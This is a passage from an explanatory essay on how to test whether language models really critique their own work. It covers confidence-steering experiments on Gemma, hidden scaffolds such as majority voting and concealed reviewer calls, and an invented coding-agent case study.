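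The lack of an effect can be misleading too. When Kumaran and colleagues replaced the activations at the line break with an average, Gemma detected errors as well as before, because the last token of the answer carried the same information. When they replaced the activations at both positions at a middle layer, d′ fell to 0.31, compared with 0.82 when they replaced only those at the last token of the answer. An experimenter who tested only the line break would have wrongly concluded that its signal had no role.

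Turning a signal up or down does less damage than removing it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) steered Gemma's confidence while it answered multiple-choice questions that it could decline. Gemma declined 66.5% of them when steered toward low confidence and 7.0% when steered toward high confidence. Its accuracy on the questions it answered changed much less, from 59.2% to 53.7%.

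They attribute 67.1% of the effect to changes in confidence (monitoring) and 26.2% to changes in the rule for acting on it (control). The two are not fully separated, because their measure of confidence includes the probability that the model assigns to declining, which largely determines whether it declines. The prompt also encouraged the model to decline when in doubt. The experiment measured whether Gemma declined a question, not whether it went back to revise an answer.

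### Hidden scaffolds

These tests assume that the experimenter knows where the model ends and the software around it begins. A product may run several samples or reviewers behind one interface and show only the result. Suppose a model is right 60% of the time and the product takes a majority vote over five independent attempts. Even if all the wrong attempts agree, the product will be right about 68% of the time. A user who knows how the model performs alone could mistake the extra eight points for self-checking.

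Anthropic documents the grader in its Outcomes feature. If a company ran the same grading loop without telling its users, its model would seem to check its sources unprompted.

A developer can also make the opposite mistake and credit a critic that was inactive. In Mirzaei's version of Reflexion, the scaffold prompted the model to judge whether its answer was correct and started a retry only if the model answered no. The smallest model answered yes on every question, so it never reflected or retried. It scored 74.0% on grade-school math, compared with 72.0% for a single ordinary answer, and a developer who saw only those scores could easily have credited the reflection step for the difference.

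Response times and prices give users some clues, but a slow answer may come from a long reasoning trace as easily as from a hidden reviewer. A complete log of the model calls and their prompts would show whether there was a hidden reviewer. Running an open-weight model on one's own computer also rules out hidden software, but the results apply to that model, not to products built on it.

Access therefore limits what each group can conclude. Users can plant errors, request fresh attempts and switch off the reviews they know about. An outside evaluator with special access could also get call logs, raw reasoning traces and permission to write the start of the model's reply. Tsui notes that most closed models don't allow the last of these. The tests on activations require access to the network itself, so the researchers who studied confidence used GPT-4o for their main behavioral analysis but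 Gemma for the steering. Developers can run all six tests on their own models, but they have a commercial interest in the results.

### A coding agent that seems to check itself

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a user wants to know whether a commercial coding agent criticizes its own work. During ordinary jobs, the user pauses the agent 200 times and edits code it has just written, planting a bug in 100 cases and making a harmless change in the other 100. The agent then continues without any instruction to check. It fixes 64 of the bugs, including nearly all the obvious ones and about a third of the subtle ones, and alters 5 of the harmless changes. That gives a d′ of about 2.0, so something in the product can tell faulty code from sound code.

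The user then plants 100 similar bugs in code that is credited to a colleague in the project's records. The agent fixes 66 of them, so it seems to have no blind spot for its own work. The results of both tests suggest that the critic is internal.

Then the developer gives an outside evaluator the log of model calls. The log shows that before each of the agent's steps, the scaffold sends any recently changed code to a second model call with an instruction to look for bugs, then adds the findings to the agent's prompt. The developer switches this call off and the evaluator repeats the first test. Now the agent fixes 11 of 100 bugs and alters 4 of 100 harmless changes, and d′ falls to about 0.5. Most of the criticism had come from the hidden reviewer. The attribution test had missed it because the reviewer examined all changed code the same way, no matter who wrote it.

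The remaining difference between 11 and 4 could reflect a weak internal critic or chance, and the evaluator would need several hundred more trials to find out. Either way, a customer who moved the same model to a scaffold without that reviewer would lose most of the checking.
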